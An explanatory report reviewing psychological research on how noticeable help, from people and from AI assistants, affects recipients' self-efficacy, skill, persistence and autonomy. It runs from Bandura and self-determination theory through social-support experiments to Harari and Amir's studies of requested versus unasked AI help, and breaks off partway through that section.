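# How conspicuous help from AI assistants can undermine users' self-efficacy and autonomy

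## How can help harm the person who gets it?

Help can solve a person's problem and still leave them less sure of their ability, less practised, quicker to give up, or less in charge of what they are doing. Psychologists have studied these harms in help between people since the 1980s. Since about 2023, researchers have also looked for them in help from AI assistants, the chat programs and built-in writing tools that draft text, write code and answer questions. Much of the worry concerns conspicuous help, which is help that the recipient recognises as help.

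Ruth, a hypothetical junior consultant, has to present sales figures to a client on Thursday. On Tuesday evening she uploads the figures to an AI assistant and gets back twelve good, finished slides with speaker notes. She changes the title and presents them, and the client is satisfied. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) built their experiments around a similar client presentation. They chose this task because most office workers have done something like it, AI could plausibly help with it, and other people judge the presenter's competence by the result.

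### Four outcomes of one draft

The draft solved Ruth's problem. It may also have changed four other things, and these need not move together.

| Outcome | The question in Ruth's case | A common way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | Does she believe she could make such a presentation herself? | A rating of confidence in doing the task alone |
| Skill | Could she in fact make a good one without the assistant? | An unassisted test, which people take after the researchers have removed the AI |
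| Persistence | How long does she stay with a difficult slide before giving up? | Time spent on hard problems, or the number of problems people skip |
| Autonomy | Do the argument and the recommendation express her own judgment? | Ratings of control over the work and ownership of the result |

Suppose the client's praise convinces Ruth that she has a gift for presentations. Her self-efficacy has risen, but her skill hasn't, because she didn't practise. Suppose instead that she studies the draft and works out why the costs come before the forecast, but also sees how much better it is than anything she has written. Her skill has improved, but she feels less capable. Her persistence can also change while her skill and confidence stay the same, if she has got used to getting answers in seconds. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) treats giving up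 and unassisted performance as separate outcomes.

The wording of a survey question determines what it measures. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) asked people writing an essay with a chat assistant to rate, after each exchange, how confident they were of completing the task "on your own". A separate question covered trust in the assistant, and two more at the end covered control over the writing process and feeling like the text's author. Without the words "on your own", Ruth could truthfully report high confidence in what she and the assistant could do as a team. Some researchers do want to measure confidence in working with AI. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) describes a scale for "AI self-efficacy", a person's belief in their ability to use and interact with AI. It also describes a survey in which Lee and colleagues separated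 confidence in doing a task without AI, confidence in the AI, and confidence in one's ability to evaluate what the AI produces. Ruth could be high on any one of these and low on the others.

### Self-efficacy and where it comes from

In *Self-efficacy*, the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura (1977) defined an efficacy expectation as "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required" to produce an outcome. He distinguished it from an outcome expectation, the belief that the behaviour would work if someone did it. Ruth may be certain that a clear presentation would win over the client but doubt that she can give one. Bandura thought that this doubt would determine what she does.

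Efficacy expectations vary in magnitude, generality and strength. Magnitude is how difficult a task the person expects to manage. Ruth may trust herself with an internal update but not with a client meeting. Generality is how far the expectations extend to other tasks, for instance from slides to written reports. Strength is how well they hold up after a bad experience. Asking a single question about confidence can miss a change in any of these.

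In Bandura's account, self-efficacy influences which tasks people take on, how much effort they make and how long they keep going when things go badly. This connects the first outcome in the table to the third. He added that people also need a reason to act and the component skills, without which even a confident person will fail.

Bandura named four sources of information that people use to judge their own efficacy. He was writing mainly about treating phobias, so applying the list to an office worker with an AI assistant extends his theory. The list still gives fairly definite expectations about how a finished draft from the assistant would affect the worker's self-efficacy.

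**One's own successes.** Bandura considered this the most influential source, and it is the one the draft largely removes. Ruth does not find the structure, cut the slide that was not working, or discover at eleven at night that the argument finally holds together. She also loses the setbacks, which can be useful: in Bandura's view, failures that a person later overcomes by effort can strengthen persistence. (Early and repeated failures have the opposite effect, so the draft may spare her some damage as well.)

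Ruth still succeeds on Thursday, but under Bandura's theory that success could lower or raise her self-efficacy, depending on whom she credits. Bandura expected successes to raise self-efficacy more when people attribute them to skill than when they attribute them to luck or "special external aids". He thought more extensive aids make the outside explanation more likely, and twelve finished slides are an extensive aid. But he also held that when people see a result as their own doing, success with little effort suggests high ability and raises self-efficacy strongly. If Ruth comes to regard the slides as hers, the ease of producing them could inflate her confidence.

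**Watching others.** Seeing someone else succeed can persuade a person that they could too. Bandura thought this worked better when the model resembles the observer and visibly struggles before succeeding. An observer can attribute an effortless performance to special expertise. The assistant is very unlike Ruth. It produces the slides faster than she can read them, and she sees almost none of the work behind them. An assistant that showed her a rough outline and its revisions would provide somewhat more of this source of self-efficacy, though it is an open question whether people treat a program as a model for themselves at all.

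Encouragement can raise self-efficacy, but Bandura expected the gain to be weak and easy to lose unless the person also has the conditions for success. Help can have the opposite effect when it suggests, openly or by implication, that the person cannot cope alone. This report calls such a suggestion an inefficacy message, whether or not anyone intends it. If Ruth asks for advice on one slide and receives a full replacement for all twelve, she may conclude that the rest were no good either. A friendly note praising her strong start would not necessarily change her mind.

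**Bodily and emotional state.** People read their own tension as a sign of how well they are likely to cope. The draft should help here, because it removes Ruth's dread on Tuesday night. But her calm may depend on the assistant being there. Bandura noted that people can act boldly in safe conditions and still doubt how they would do in less protected ones. Ruth may feel relaxed about the slides but terrified of the first question they don't cover.

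### Competence, relatedness and autonomy

While self-efficacy is a belief about a task, the self-determination theory developed by psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci starts from needs. Their 2000 overview, *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, proposed that people have three innate psychological needs and do badly when any of them goes unmet. Competence is the need to feel effective at what one does. Relatedness is the need to feel connected to other people and to belong. Autonomy is the need to experience one's actions as one's own.

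They also claimed that feeling competent does not increase intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something because it is interesting in itself) unless the person also feels that the action was self-determined. Ruth could therefore feel capable on Thursday and still lose interest in the work if she felt she was reading out someone else's presentation.

An AI assistant differs most plainly from a colleague when it comes to the need for relatedness. A colleague who stays late to help Ruth with slides does her a favour, which she may return and which may show her that somebody cares how Thursday goes. A person's help can therefore undermine one need while meeting another. If an AI cannot meet the need for relatedness, its help may lack that compensation, though it may also spare the user the embarrassment of owing someone. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) examines relatedness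 in tutoring, where it means a sense of belonging and a good relationship with the tutor.

The term "autonomy" causes the most confusion, because in ordinary speech an autonomous person is one who manages alone. Psychologists have used the word to mean both independence and volitional functioning, which is its meaning in self-determination theory. *Autonomy in adolescence* (Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste, 2024) traces a long dispute in research on teenagers to the difference between these two senses. By autonomy, Ryan and Deci mean the feeling of volition that can accompany any act, "whether dependent or independent". Their later encyclopedia entry, *Self-Determination Theory* (2022), adds that people can be "autonomously dependent" on their partners.

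People can easily be independent without being autonomous, and vice versa. If Ruth hands the charts to the assistant because she would rather spend her evening on the recommendation, she depends on it but acts autonomously. If she draws every chart by hand because her manager has banned AI, and she thinks the ban is silly, she is independent but acts under pressure. The pressure can also come from within, as when people take in a rule without really accepting it and follow it to avoid guilt or protect their pride. Ryan and Deci call this introjection. If Ruth makes her own slides only because she would otherwise feel like a cheat, she is low in autonomy, however little help she gets.

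The amount of AI help a person uses is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. A better measure is whether the person would stand behind the choices in the result. Suppose the draft recommends closing the client's smallest warehouse, and Ruth, who would have advised against it, lets the slide stand because it looks well argued. She has lost some autonomy even if she wrote the other eleven slides herself. Surveys can miss this loss because Ruth may feel in control of the process and not notice that the recommendation isn't hers. Bradshaw and Ryan note in *Autonomy Deeply Considered* that a few self-report questions can often assess autonomy well but do not cover the whole concept, which the paper distinguishes from independence, freedom and individualism.

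### How the help arrives

Ruth could receive the same twelve slides with or without noticing that she had been helped. *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, a review article in a psychology journal, defines visible support as direct and recognised by the recipient as help, and invisible support as help given so indirectly that the recipient does not interpret it as help. Support can be invisible because Ruth doesn't know that anything happened, as when a colleague quietly corrects a wrong total in the spreadsheet before she opens it. It can also be invisible because she knows what happened but doesn't think of it as help, as when the colleague mentions over lunch how he once opened a talk to the same client. Visibility therefore depends on how the recipient understands the act, so the same act can be visible to one person and invisible to another. Help requested from a chat assistant is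 visible almost by definition. Spelling correction and automatic alignment of text boxes are harder to classify, since people see them work but may have stopped thinking of them as help.

Help also differs in who initiates it. The recipient asks for reactive help, while anticipatory help comes unasked. Harari and Amir divide anticipatory help into offering, where the system suggests help and waits for the user to accept, and providing, where it helps without waiting. The draft was reactive help because Ruth asked for it on Tuesday. If the assistant had proposed to take over in a pop-up message while she was typing, that would have been offering. If she had returned from making tea to find the slides already written, that would have been providing.

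Harari and Amir care about this because of self-threat, the feeling that an event calls one's competence or independence into question. When Ruth asks for help, she is free to put the request down to being busy or hating formatting. Help she did not ask for needs another explanation, and an obvious one is that she looked as if she needed it. Self-threat differs from self-efficacy, though. Ruth could feel insulted by the pop-up and remain entirely sure of her ability, and that confidence might even be why she feels insulted.

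### Reading an effect size

Studies of help use different scales, so researchers often report their results as an effect size called Cohen's d. It is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means that the calculation combines the spread within the two groups, giving more weight to the larger one.

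Suppose fifty people prepare a presentation alone and fifty others receive a finished draft. Afterwards, everyone rates from 1 to 7 how confident they are that they could make a presentation on their own. The first group averages 5.0 and the second 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group. The difference of 0.6 is half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The groups would still overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the unaided group would be more confident than a randomly chosen person from the draft group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

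By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature and working out its practical consequences. For example, an effect on suicide would matter a great deal even at a d of 0.1.

Two studies can also report quite different values of d for the same drop in confidence because their designs differ. Suppose researchers measure the same people before and after they receive a draft, and confidence again falls by 0.6 points. Some versions of d then divide this change by the spread of the individual changes, which is smaller when people stay in roughly the same rank order. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, that spread is about 0.76, so the fall of 0.6 points gives d = 0.79.

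### The claim in a strong and a weaker form

The strong form of the claim about conspicuous help is that noticing help lowers the recipient's self-efficacy. The recipient supposedly notices the help, takes it to mean that they could not have managed alone, and comes to believe this. A fair test therefore has to compare people who receive the same help and differ only in whether they recognise it. Psychologists attempted this comparison in experiments on support between people.

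Any of the steps can fail. A consultant who has given fifty presentations and asks for a draft to save an evening has no reason to infer anything about their ability from getting one. A finished draft might also lower Ruth's self-efficacy in another way, because she missed a chance to succeed at the task herself. In that case the problem is how much of the work the assistant did, and making its contribution less noticeable would at best protect her confidence without giving her any more practice.

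In 1977, Bandura rejected a claim similar to the strong claim. Some writers had concluded that people can convince themselves of their competence only if they work unaided or under inconspicuous influences. He thought a therapist could give powerful, open help at the start, as long as the therapist then withdrew it and the client went on to succeed alone. On this view, whether Ruth makes the next presentation herself matters more than whether she notices the help on Tuesday.

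The weaker form is that some noticeable help lowers self-efficacy under certain conditions. The theories above suggest this may happen when the help is unrequested, when it replaces the whole task though a hint would have been enough, when the task matters to the person's sense of who they are, or when the person gets no later chance to succeed alone. This version is much easier to believe but also harder to disprove, because its defenders can always say that a study finding no harm lacked the right conditions. It is therefore worth testing only if researchers name those conditions in advance.

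## Does noticeable support from other people lower one's sense of competence?

People who believe that others would help them in a crisis tend to be healthier and less depressed than people who don't, but receiving help often does little for them. In *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, Shrout, Bolger and colleagues call this one of "the important puzzles in the social support literature". They list studies in which people who felt supported recovered faster from surgery and had fewer complications in pregnancy, and others in which particular acts of support had no benefit or left the recipient feeling worse. In *We Feel Good*, a diary study of 99 couples, people were in a slightly better mood on days when they gave their partner more support than usual, but their partners were not.

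Part of the explanation may be that people get help when they are in trouble, so help accompanies distress even when it works. Some help is also clumsy or irrelevant. But psychologists came to suspect that even competent, well-meant help has a downside, because a person who notices it also realizes that someone thought they needed it.

Experiments support part of this suspicion. Advice upset people when it implied they could not manage, but equally noticeable advice without that implication did not. It is much less certain whether noticed help lowers self-efficacy, because most of the research measured mood.

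### Help as a threat to self-esteem

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Recipient Reactions to Aid* (Fisher, Nadler and Whitcher-Alagna, 1982), a review of research on how people respond to help. In their account, help can support self-esteem because it solves a problem and suggests somebody cares. It can also threaten self-esteem, because it may imply the recipient is inferior to the helper or dependent on them, and because many people grow up believing they should manage alone. Which effect is stronger depends on the helper, the kind of help, the recipient and the situation. For example, Ruth might be glad of a senior partner's corrections to her slides but mortified by the same corrections from someone who joined the firm when she did.

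According to the theory, people who receive threatening help feel worse, think less of the helper and avoid asking again, but they also try harder to solve the problem themselves. People who receive supportive help like it and have less reason to become independent of it. Unpleasant help could therefore lead to more effort than pleasant help, which is hard to reconcile with Bandura's view that people who doubt their ability give up sooner. Nadler and Fisher later suggested that the response to threatening help depends on perceived control, with people trying harder if they think they can change their situation and becoming helpless if they think they can't.

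Self-esteem, a person's general opinion of their own worth, is broader than self-efficacy, so a threat to it doesn't necessarily lower their confidence in their ability to do a particular task.

### Two diary studies of the bar exam

Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) proposed that the most effective support goes unnoticed. They studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. In daily diaries, the examinees noted whether they had received emotional support, and their partners noted whether they had given any. Many acts of support appeared only in the partner's diary, and Bolger and colleagues treated these as invisible support.

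Examinees who reported receiving emotional support on one day tended to be more anxious and depressed on the next. When partners reported giving support, however, the examinees tended to be less depressed the next day, once the analysis had adjusted for what the examinees themselves reported. A simplified version of the calculation makes the logic easier to follow:

depressed mood tomorrow = a + b × (mood today) + r × (examinee reports support) + p × (partner reports support)

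Each report counts as 1 if the person recorded support that day and 0 if not, so only p applies on a day of invisible support, while both r and p apply when both partners record the support. Bolger and colleagues found a positive r and a negative p, so examinees did best after days when their partner had supported them without their noticing. For example, if r were 0.2 and p were −0.2, support that both partners recorded would leave the next day's mood unchanged, while support that only the partner recorded would improve it by 0.2 points.

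Support was not assigned at random, so other explanations are possible. Distress might cause support, if partners step in when they see the examinee becoming very upset. Adjusting for today's mood is meant to account for this. Seidman, Shrout and Bolger also simulated data in which distress led to support and support did no harm, then ran the same kind of analysis. Shrout and colleagues report that the analysis did not falsely show support to be harmful.

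The researchers found it harder to rule out a third factor that causes both the support and the distress. For example, as the exam approaches, examinees become more anxious and partners become more attentive. In the simulations, such a factor could make support falsely appear to increase distress, but the researchers thought it unlikely to produce an effect as large as the one they had found. Weekends could distort the results in the opposite direction, since couples spend more time together and examinees are less distressed. Adjusting for weekends and the number of days until the exam changed the results little.

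A mismatch between two diaries can have several causes. An examinee might leave the box for support unticked because the partner's support was subtle, because the examinee forgot, or because a hug felt like affection rather than support. A yes-or-no diary cannot distinguish these cases. *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* adds that "no support" can describe an uneventful day or a day on which the partner was actively unhelpful.

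The type of support also mattered. Shrout, Herman and Bolger reanalysed the same diaries in 2006 and found that noticed emotional support preceded more anger, anxiety and depression. Unnoticed emotional support brought no benefit for anger, fatigue or vigour. Receiving practical support, by contrast, did not predict significantly worse moods the next day, and examinees were less tired and more vigorous after days on which their partners reported giving it. Help with a set of slides is practical, so the findings on emotional support may not apply to it.

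The same group then repeated the study with more than three times as many couples. They recruited final-year law students in the summers of 2001 to 2003 and analysed diaries from 312 examinees and 310 partners, who recorded their moods morning and evening. Shrout and colleagues first used the same statistical model as before, so a change of method could not explain any difference in the results. This time, unnoticed support showed no advantage. In the last week before the exam, emotional support reported by partners was associated with an increase of about 0.10 points in examinees' anxiety the next evening, on a scale from 0 to 4. Support reported by examinees was associated with an increase of 0.09 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, but also with significantly more vigour.

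The harm from noticed emotional support did not reappear over shorter intervals. On the morning after partners reported giving emotional support, examinees were angrier, more anxious, more tired and more depressed. The support that examinees themselves reported was not significantly related to any of these moods. On the same evening, examinees who had noticed emotional support were less angry and more vigorous. Practical support seemed fairly harmless throughout, though examinees who noticed it were somewhat more anxious the following evening.

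The researchers had not expected this and wrote that the results led them to "back off from this simple take home message" about invisible support. The larger study deserves more weight than the original. It doesn't show that unnoticed support is harmful, because partners may give most comfort on days that are going badly in ways the diaries missed, but the same objection applies to the original finding. Neither study is good evidence that noticing help causes harm, and both measured moods, so they could not have detected a change in self-efficacy.

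### Three experiments with a speech

Bolger and Amarel (2007), in *Effects of Social Support Visibility on Adjustment to Stress*, randomly assigned the support each participant received so that they could test whether it caused changes in distress. Across three experiments, 257 female university students learned that they would have to give a speech that others would evaluate. Another student, secretly working for the researchers, then either said something supportive or did not. The main outcome was how much each woman's distress rose, on a scale from 0 to 10.

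The first experiment tested advice. In the visible version, the other student told the participant to summarise her points at the beginning and "make a strong conclusion at the end". In the invisible version, the student put the same idea to the experimenter as a question while the participant listened. Distress rose by 3.13 points among women who received the advice directly and by 1.05 points among those who overheard it. Both groups heard the same information about giving a speech, so the quality of the advice does not explain the difference.

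In the second experiment, the student offered reassurance. Distress rose by 2.22 points when the reassurance was direct, by 0.87 when it was indirect and by 1.65 when there was none. From these averages, indirect reassurance seems to have been better than none and direct reassurance worse, but the advantage of invisible support over no support was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments.

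Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. Moll, Rees and Freeman, in *Enacted support and golf-putting performance*, write that overheard advice reduced emotional reactions compared with both direct advice and no support, but the evidence is much stronger for the comparison with direct advice. On this evidence, a helper who gives advice would do better to give it indirectly, but saying nothing might work about as well.

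Bolger and Amarel considered two explanations for why direct help upset people. Recipients might compare themselves with the helper and feel inferior, or they might take the help as a sign that they were not capable. The researchers found considerable evidence for the second explanation and none for the first.

The third experiment is the most important because it separated the inefficacy message from visibility. When the student gave advice directly and implied that the participant needed it, the participant's distress increased. Equally direct advice did not have this effect when the student added, "I don't think that you need any help". Visibility alone made practically no difference (d = −0.02). The first experiment had not separated the two, since a stranger who volunteers advice on your speech presumably thinks you need it.

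This result counts against the strong claim that noticing help is what causes the harm, because the women in the harmless version almost certainly noticed the advice. It fits the weaker claim that noticeable help hurts under some conditions, and it identifies one of them.

However, the added sentence, "I don't think that you need any help", is also a compliment, as well as removing an insult. Perhaps the compliment calmed the women, and would have done so without any advice. The estimated effect of visibility was close to zero, but an experiment of this size can't rule out a small effect in either direction. All the participants were female students taking advice from a stranger shortly before a speech, when another person's low opinion may sting more than usual.

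Distress is also different from self-efficacy. The researchers found that changes in perceived efficacy partly accounted for the effect of advice on distress, but accounts differ on whose judgment of efficacy they measured. Moll and colleagues refer to the participants' own self-efficacy, while Girme, Overall and Simpson (2013) describe the measure as how competent participants thought others considered them. If the second description is right, a woman could score low because she thought the other student had underestimated her, even if she was still confident about giving the speech.

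### What happened to self-efficacy

Howland and Simpson (2010) recorded 85 couples in a seven-minute conversation about something one partner wanted to change about themselves, such as poor time management or cynicism. To measure that partner's sense of efficacy, they had them rate how "self-sufficient", "competent" and "capable" they felt before and after the conversation. Eight observers watched the recordings and judged how much visible and invisible support the other partner gave.

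For practical support, recipients' sense of efficacy rose most when observers saw a lot of invisible support but recipients reported relatively little. Invisible emotional support had no such effect. The researchers expected this, since comforting someone implies less than advising them does about whether they can handle a problem.

This is the most direct evidence that subtle help can protect a sense of competence, but it does not show that obvious help damages it. The amount of visible practical support had no relation to changes in efficacy. Even the recipients whom the analysis treated as perceiving little support had noticed a fair amount of it. They rated the practical support they had received at around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with an average of 5.5 for all recipients.

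Invisible support also differed from visible support in ways other than visibility. Observers counted support as invisible when partners spoke as equals, drew attention away from the recipient's shortcomings, or used themselves or a third person as an example. If a husband describes how he finally learned to keep a calendar, his wife may not notice that he is helping her. But she also hears how someone like her struggled and then succeeded, which is one of Bandura's four sources of self-efficacy. Her confidence might have risen just as much if he had told her he was going to help. Nobody told the partners how to behave, so the couples who had these easy, indirect conversations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

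Moll and colleagues ran an experiment with a task whose results they could measure in centimetres. They randomly divided 105 students with little or no golf experience into five groups of 21. Each student was about to take ten putts from three metres, with prize money for the best five and a public leader board. Another student, who had supposedly just finished, then made a scripted remark, which was either advice to relax, take one's time and focus on the target, or encouragement that there was nothing to worry about. In the direct versions, he spoke to the participant. In the indirect versions, he spoke to the experimenter, saying either that "everyone" would do well (encouragement) or that "everyone" would do well by following the advice.

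Before putting, participants rated how confident they were of reaching each of ten levels of accuracy. The self-efficacy score is the average of these ratings.

| What the other student did | Average distance from target (cm) | Self-efficacy (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave advice directly | 56.2 | 40.1 |
| Gave advice indirectly | 49.3 | 46.1 |
| Gave encouragement directly | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| Gave encouragement indirectly | 71.7 | 52.9 |
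| Gave neither | 67.2 | 44.7 |

Participants who were encouraged directly putted significantly better than both those who received no encouragement and those who heard that everyone would do fine. The difference may have little to do with noticing support, because the two remarks had different meanings. "I am sure you can do well" is a judgment about a particular person, while a prediction that everyone will do well is hardly about that person. Hiding encouragement may therefore remove the personal judgment that makes it encouraging.

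People given indirect advice did best, and only they did significantly better than people given no support. They finished 7 centimetres closer to the target than people given direct advice, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.70), although d was 0.50. People given direct advice finished on average 11 centimetres closer than people given no support, which was not a significant difference either, so there is no evidence that direct advice made people play badly.

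The results are at most weak evidence that direct advice lowers self-efficacy. Confidence was lowest after direct advice, as one would expect if the advice implied that the recipient wasn't capable. Based on the averages and spreads in the paper, it was about 0.3 standard deviations lower than with no support and 0.4 lower than with indirect advice. The overall differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but groups of this size could easily miss effects that small. Moll and colleagues point out that beginners may also have had little basis for judging how well they would putt.

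The direct advice may not have come across as criticism. Of the 21 people who received it, 18 said afterwards that the other student had encouraged them. Someone who takes the trouble to say "take your time" may sound friendly, especially to a listener who has never played golf and has no reputation to protect. An experienced golfer might hear the same words as criticism.

The students' confidence did not explain how well they putted. Those who overheard encouragement were among the most confident but had the worst average score. Those who got direct advice were the least confident but still did better, on average, than students who got no support. A helper could therefore reasonably choose different remarks to improve someone's skill than to raise their self-efficacy.

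For *Invisible versus Visible Social Support and Social Control*, Tatar collected daily diaries from 129 older couples in which one spouse had type 2 diabetes. Tatar studied both support and social control, meaning a spouse's efforts to improve the patient's health behaviour, such as quietly steering the patient towards healthier meals. Patients reported lower self-efficacy when this control was invisible to them. Invisible support was unrelated to their negative mood.

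If the patients didn't notice their spouses' control, feeling distrusted can't explain their lower self-efficacy. Perhaps spouses intervened more when patients were already struggling, or perhaps patients who unknowingly leave the work to a spouse get fewer chances to succeed by their own efforts. The diary design cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, hiding a helper's intervention did not reliably protect the patient's confidence.

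### When people benefit from noticed support

In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable proposed that people can feel quite differently about the same amount of noticeable help depending on its responsiveness, or how much the helper seems to understand, value and care about them. They asked 67 couples who lived together to complete a questionnaire every night for two weeks. Participants reported whether they had told their partner about something bad that had happened outside the relationship, and how the partner had responded. One of the three statements about the partner was that he or she "valued my abilities and opinions", so their measure of responsiveness is partly the opposite of an inefficacy message.

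At first, Maisel and Gable's results looked like those of the original bar exam diaries. People were sadder on days when they reported receiving support than on days when neither partner shared a problem, but only slightly sadder on days when they received support without noticing it. The pattern changed when Maisel and Gable separated responsive from unresponsive support. The figures below compare each kind of day with a day on which neither partner shared a problem. Sadness, anxiety and connectedness are each measured on a five-point scale.

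| Support that day | Sadness | Anxiety | Feeling connected to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recipient reported it, low responsiveness | +0.28 | +0.32 | −0.48 |
| Only the recipient reported it, high responsiveness | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| Only the giver reported it, low responsiveness | +0.14 | +0.13 | −0.23 |
| Only the giver reported it, high responsiveness | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.06 |

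Responsive support that was noticed was not associated with greater sadness, and it brought couples closer. Unnoticed support lost its advantage when the giver had not been very responsive. Noticed support was associated with more anxiety even when it was responsive, but the comparison was with days on which nobody shared a problem. Most of those were probably days without a problem, so some of the extra anxiety may have come from the problem itself, such as a missed deadline or an argument with the boss, rather than from the conversation about it.

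Mood may have affected these ratings. A person who is miserable by bedtime may remember a kind partner as uninterested. Maisel and Gable found that people's mood on one day did not predict how responsive they thought their partner was on the next, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out within a single day. The ratings in the table also come from different people. Recipients rated the responsiveness of support they had noticed, but only the givers could rate support that recipients had missed, and they were rating their own intentions. The outcomes were mood and relationship quality, so these findings are not direct evidence about self-efficacy.

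A recipient's need for comfort matters too. Girme recorded 61 couples in New Zealand as each partner spent five minutes discussing a personal goal. Trained coders rated how much visible and invisible emotional support the other partner gave. Afterwards, the person with the goal rated their own distress and how much the conversation had helped them to change.

People who were relatively distressed found the conversation more successful when their partner gave more visible support. Each additional point of visible support on the coders' seven-point scale went with an increase of 0.32 points in the success rating, which also had seven points. Among people who were not distressed, the rating fell by 0.28 points. "Relatively distressed" meant a distress score of around 3.8 out of 7, so people could benefit from open reassurance without being severely distressed. Someone who calmly mentions that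 they want to exercise more may well take a hand on the arm and a promise that everything will be all right as a sign that their partner thinks something is wrong.

Invisible emotional support was unrelated to how people rated the conversation. Girme then followed the couples for a year, phoning them every three months to ask about their progress on their goals. People reported 0.36 points more progress for each additional point of invisible support their partners had given. Visible support was unrelated to progress. The result held after adjusting for the quality of the relationship and how often the couple continued to discuss the goal.

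Girme suggested that invisible support might have helped because it left people's confidence intact and made them take more responsibility for their goals. The study didn't test whether self-efficacy rose and then led to progress. Participants reported their own progress, and partners who are good at subtle reassurance for five minutes in a laboratory may also be supportive in other ways at home, which could explain the result. Even so, the finding means that asking people right after a conversation whether it helped can miss the kind of support associated with later success.

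*Does support need to be seen?* (2018), which combined three diary studies of 322 married couples in all, also found delayed effects. On days when people received visible support, they were more satisfied with their relationship but also more anxious. Invisible support had no detectable effect on the same day, but people were more satisfied with their relationship the day after. In one of the three studies, people were also happier the next day with household chores and the time they spent together, which may explain the delay.

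Unnoticed support is not necessarily safe, however. In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, invisible support from a partner was unrelated to depression overall but was associated with more depressive symptoms among women. People undergoing infertility treatment may want to see their partner making an effort, and a woman who does not notice her partner's support may conclude that she is facing the treatment alone.

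Reactions to support also vary with the recipient's personality. *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* followed couples for three weeks and linked emotional support to worse mood among people with dependent attitudes, who tend to stake their worth on other people's approval. Perfectionists did not show the same pattern, even though they might seem to have the most to lose from a hint that they are not managing. Such a hint may therefore be only one of several reasons why people feel worse after help, and perhaps a minor one when the help is comfort.

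In their 2019 review, *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, Zee and Bolger still describe invisible support as often more beneficial, but they also ask when people need it. That claim seems fair for advice to someone who feels under scrutiny, but too strong for emotional support between partners, given the failed replication and the fact that distressed people benefit from open reassurance.

In *Regulatory Effectiveness of Social Support*, Zee, Bolger and Higgins (2020) focused on recipients' needs rather than the visibility of support. They proposed that good support meets two needs, to understand one's situation and to feel capable of managing it. Researchers can measure these needs before anyone gives help, so the proposal is easier to test than a list of exceptions drawn up afterwards. Under this proposal, a colleague could also support Ruth well while helping her openly, by explaining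 why clients find her third slide confusing and leaving her to revise it.

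## Do people feel threatened by help from an AI?

A colleague who offers Ruth unwanted advice has presumably noticed something wrong with her slides. An AI assistant may make the same offer to everyone who opens the program, so she has less reason to feel singled out, and it won't tell her coworkers that she is struggling. One might therefore expect an AI's offer not to bother people, even if the same words from a colleague would hurt.

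On questionnaires, people reported feeling some threat from an AI's help, but their average ratings were mostly low. Workers who imagined an AI stepping in unasked reported more self-threat than workers who imagined requesting its help, especially when the task mattered to their identity or the AI was better at it than they were. The recent studies in which people used a working assistant did not measure self-threat.

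### Two experiments with an imagined presentation

Harari and Amir asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine that they were on a consulting team preparing a client presentation. Each person read one of four scenarios. In two, the worker asked for help with ideas for the next project meeting, and the helper replied, "Of course, I would be happy to help." In the other two, a message popped up while the worker was busy: "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, who wrote through Microsoft Teams.

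Participants then rated their agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the helper made them question their competence, that it challenged their ability, that it challenged their status, that it made them anxious, and that they would probably lose status if they used its ideas. The self-threat score is the average of the five ratings.

The second experiment, with 571 workers, used a fictional PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. One group imagined requesting its help. Another imagined the add-on offering to work on some ideas and asking, "Would you like me to proceed?" The third imagined it announcing that it "took the liberty of helping" and attaching a draft presentation. Harari and Amir registered this experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick a hypothesis after seeing the data.

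| Experiment | Scenario | Self-threat (1 to 7) | Willingness to accept the help (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colleague helps on request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| 1 | AI helps on request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| 1 | Colleague steps in unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| 1 | AI steps in unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| 2 | AI helps on request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| 2 | AI offers and waits for an answer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| 2 | AI provides a draft outright | 2.84 | 5.08 |

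Unasked help was more threatening than requested help in every comparison, and the difference was much larger when the help came from a person. Self-threat was one point higher after Taylor's unasked message than after the requested one (d ≈ 0.8). For ChatGPT, the difference was 0.33 points (d ≈ 0.24). It was somewhat larger in the second experiment, both for the offer (d ≈ 0.35) and for the finished draft (d ≈ 0.29).

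The difference between requested and unrequested help was smaller for ChatGPT because workers already found its help more threatening when they asked for it. Requested help scored 0.54 points higher on threat when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from Taylor (d of about 0.5), while unrequested help from the two did not differ significantly. An assistant that waits for Ruth to ask would therefore avoid some of the threat, though on these figures it would still feel slightly worse to her than asking Taylor.

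Asking for permission did not reduce the threat. Harari and Amir had thought it might, since an offer leaves the decision to the user. Self-threat was 0.09 points higher with the offer than with the finished draft, but the difference was not significant. Judging from the test they report, the data are compatible with permission lowering self-threat by up to about 0.2 points or raising it by nearly 0.4, so any benefit is probably small.

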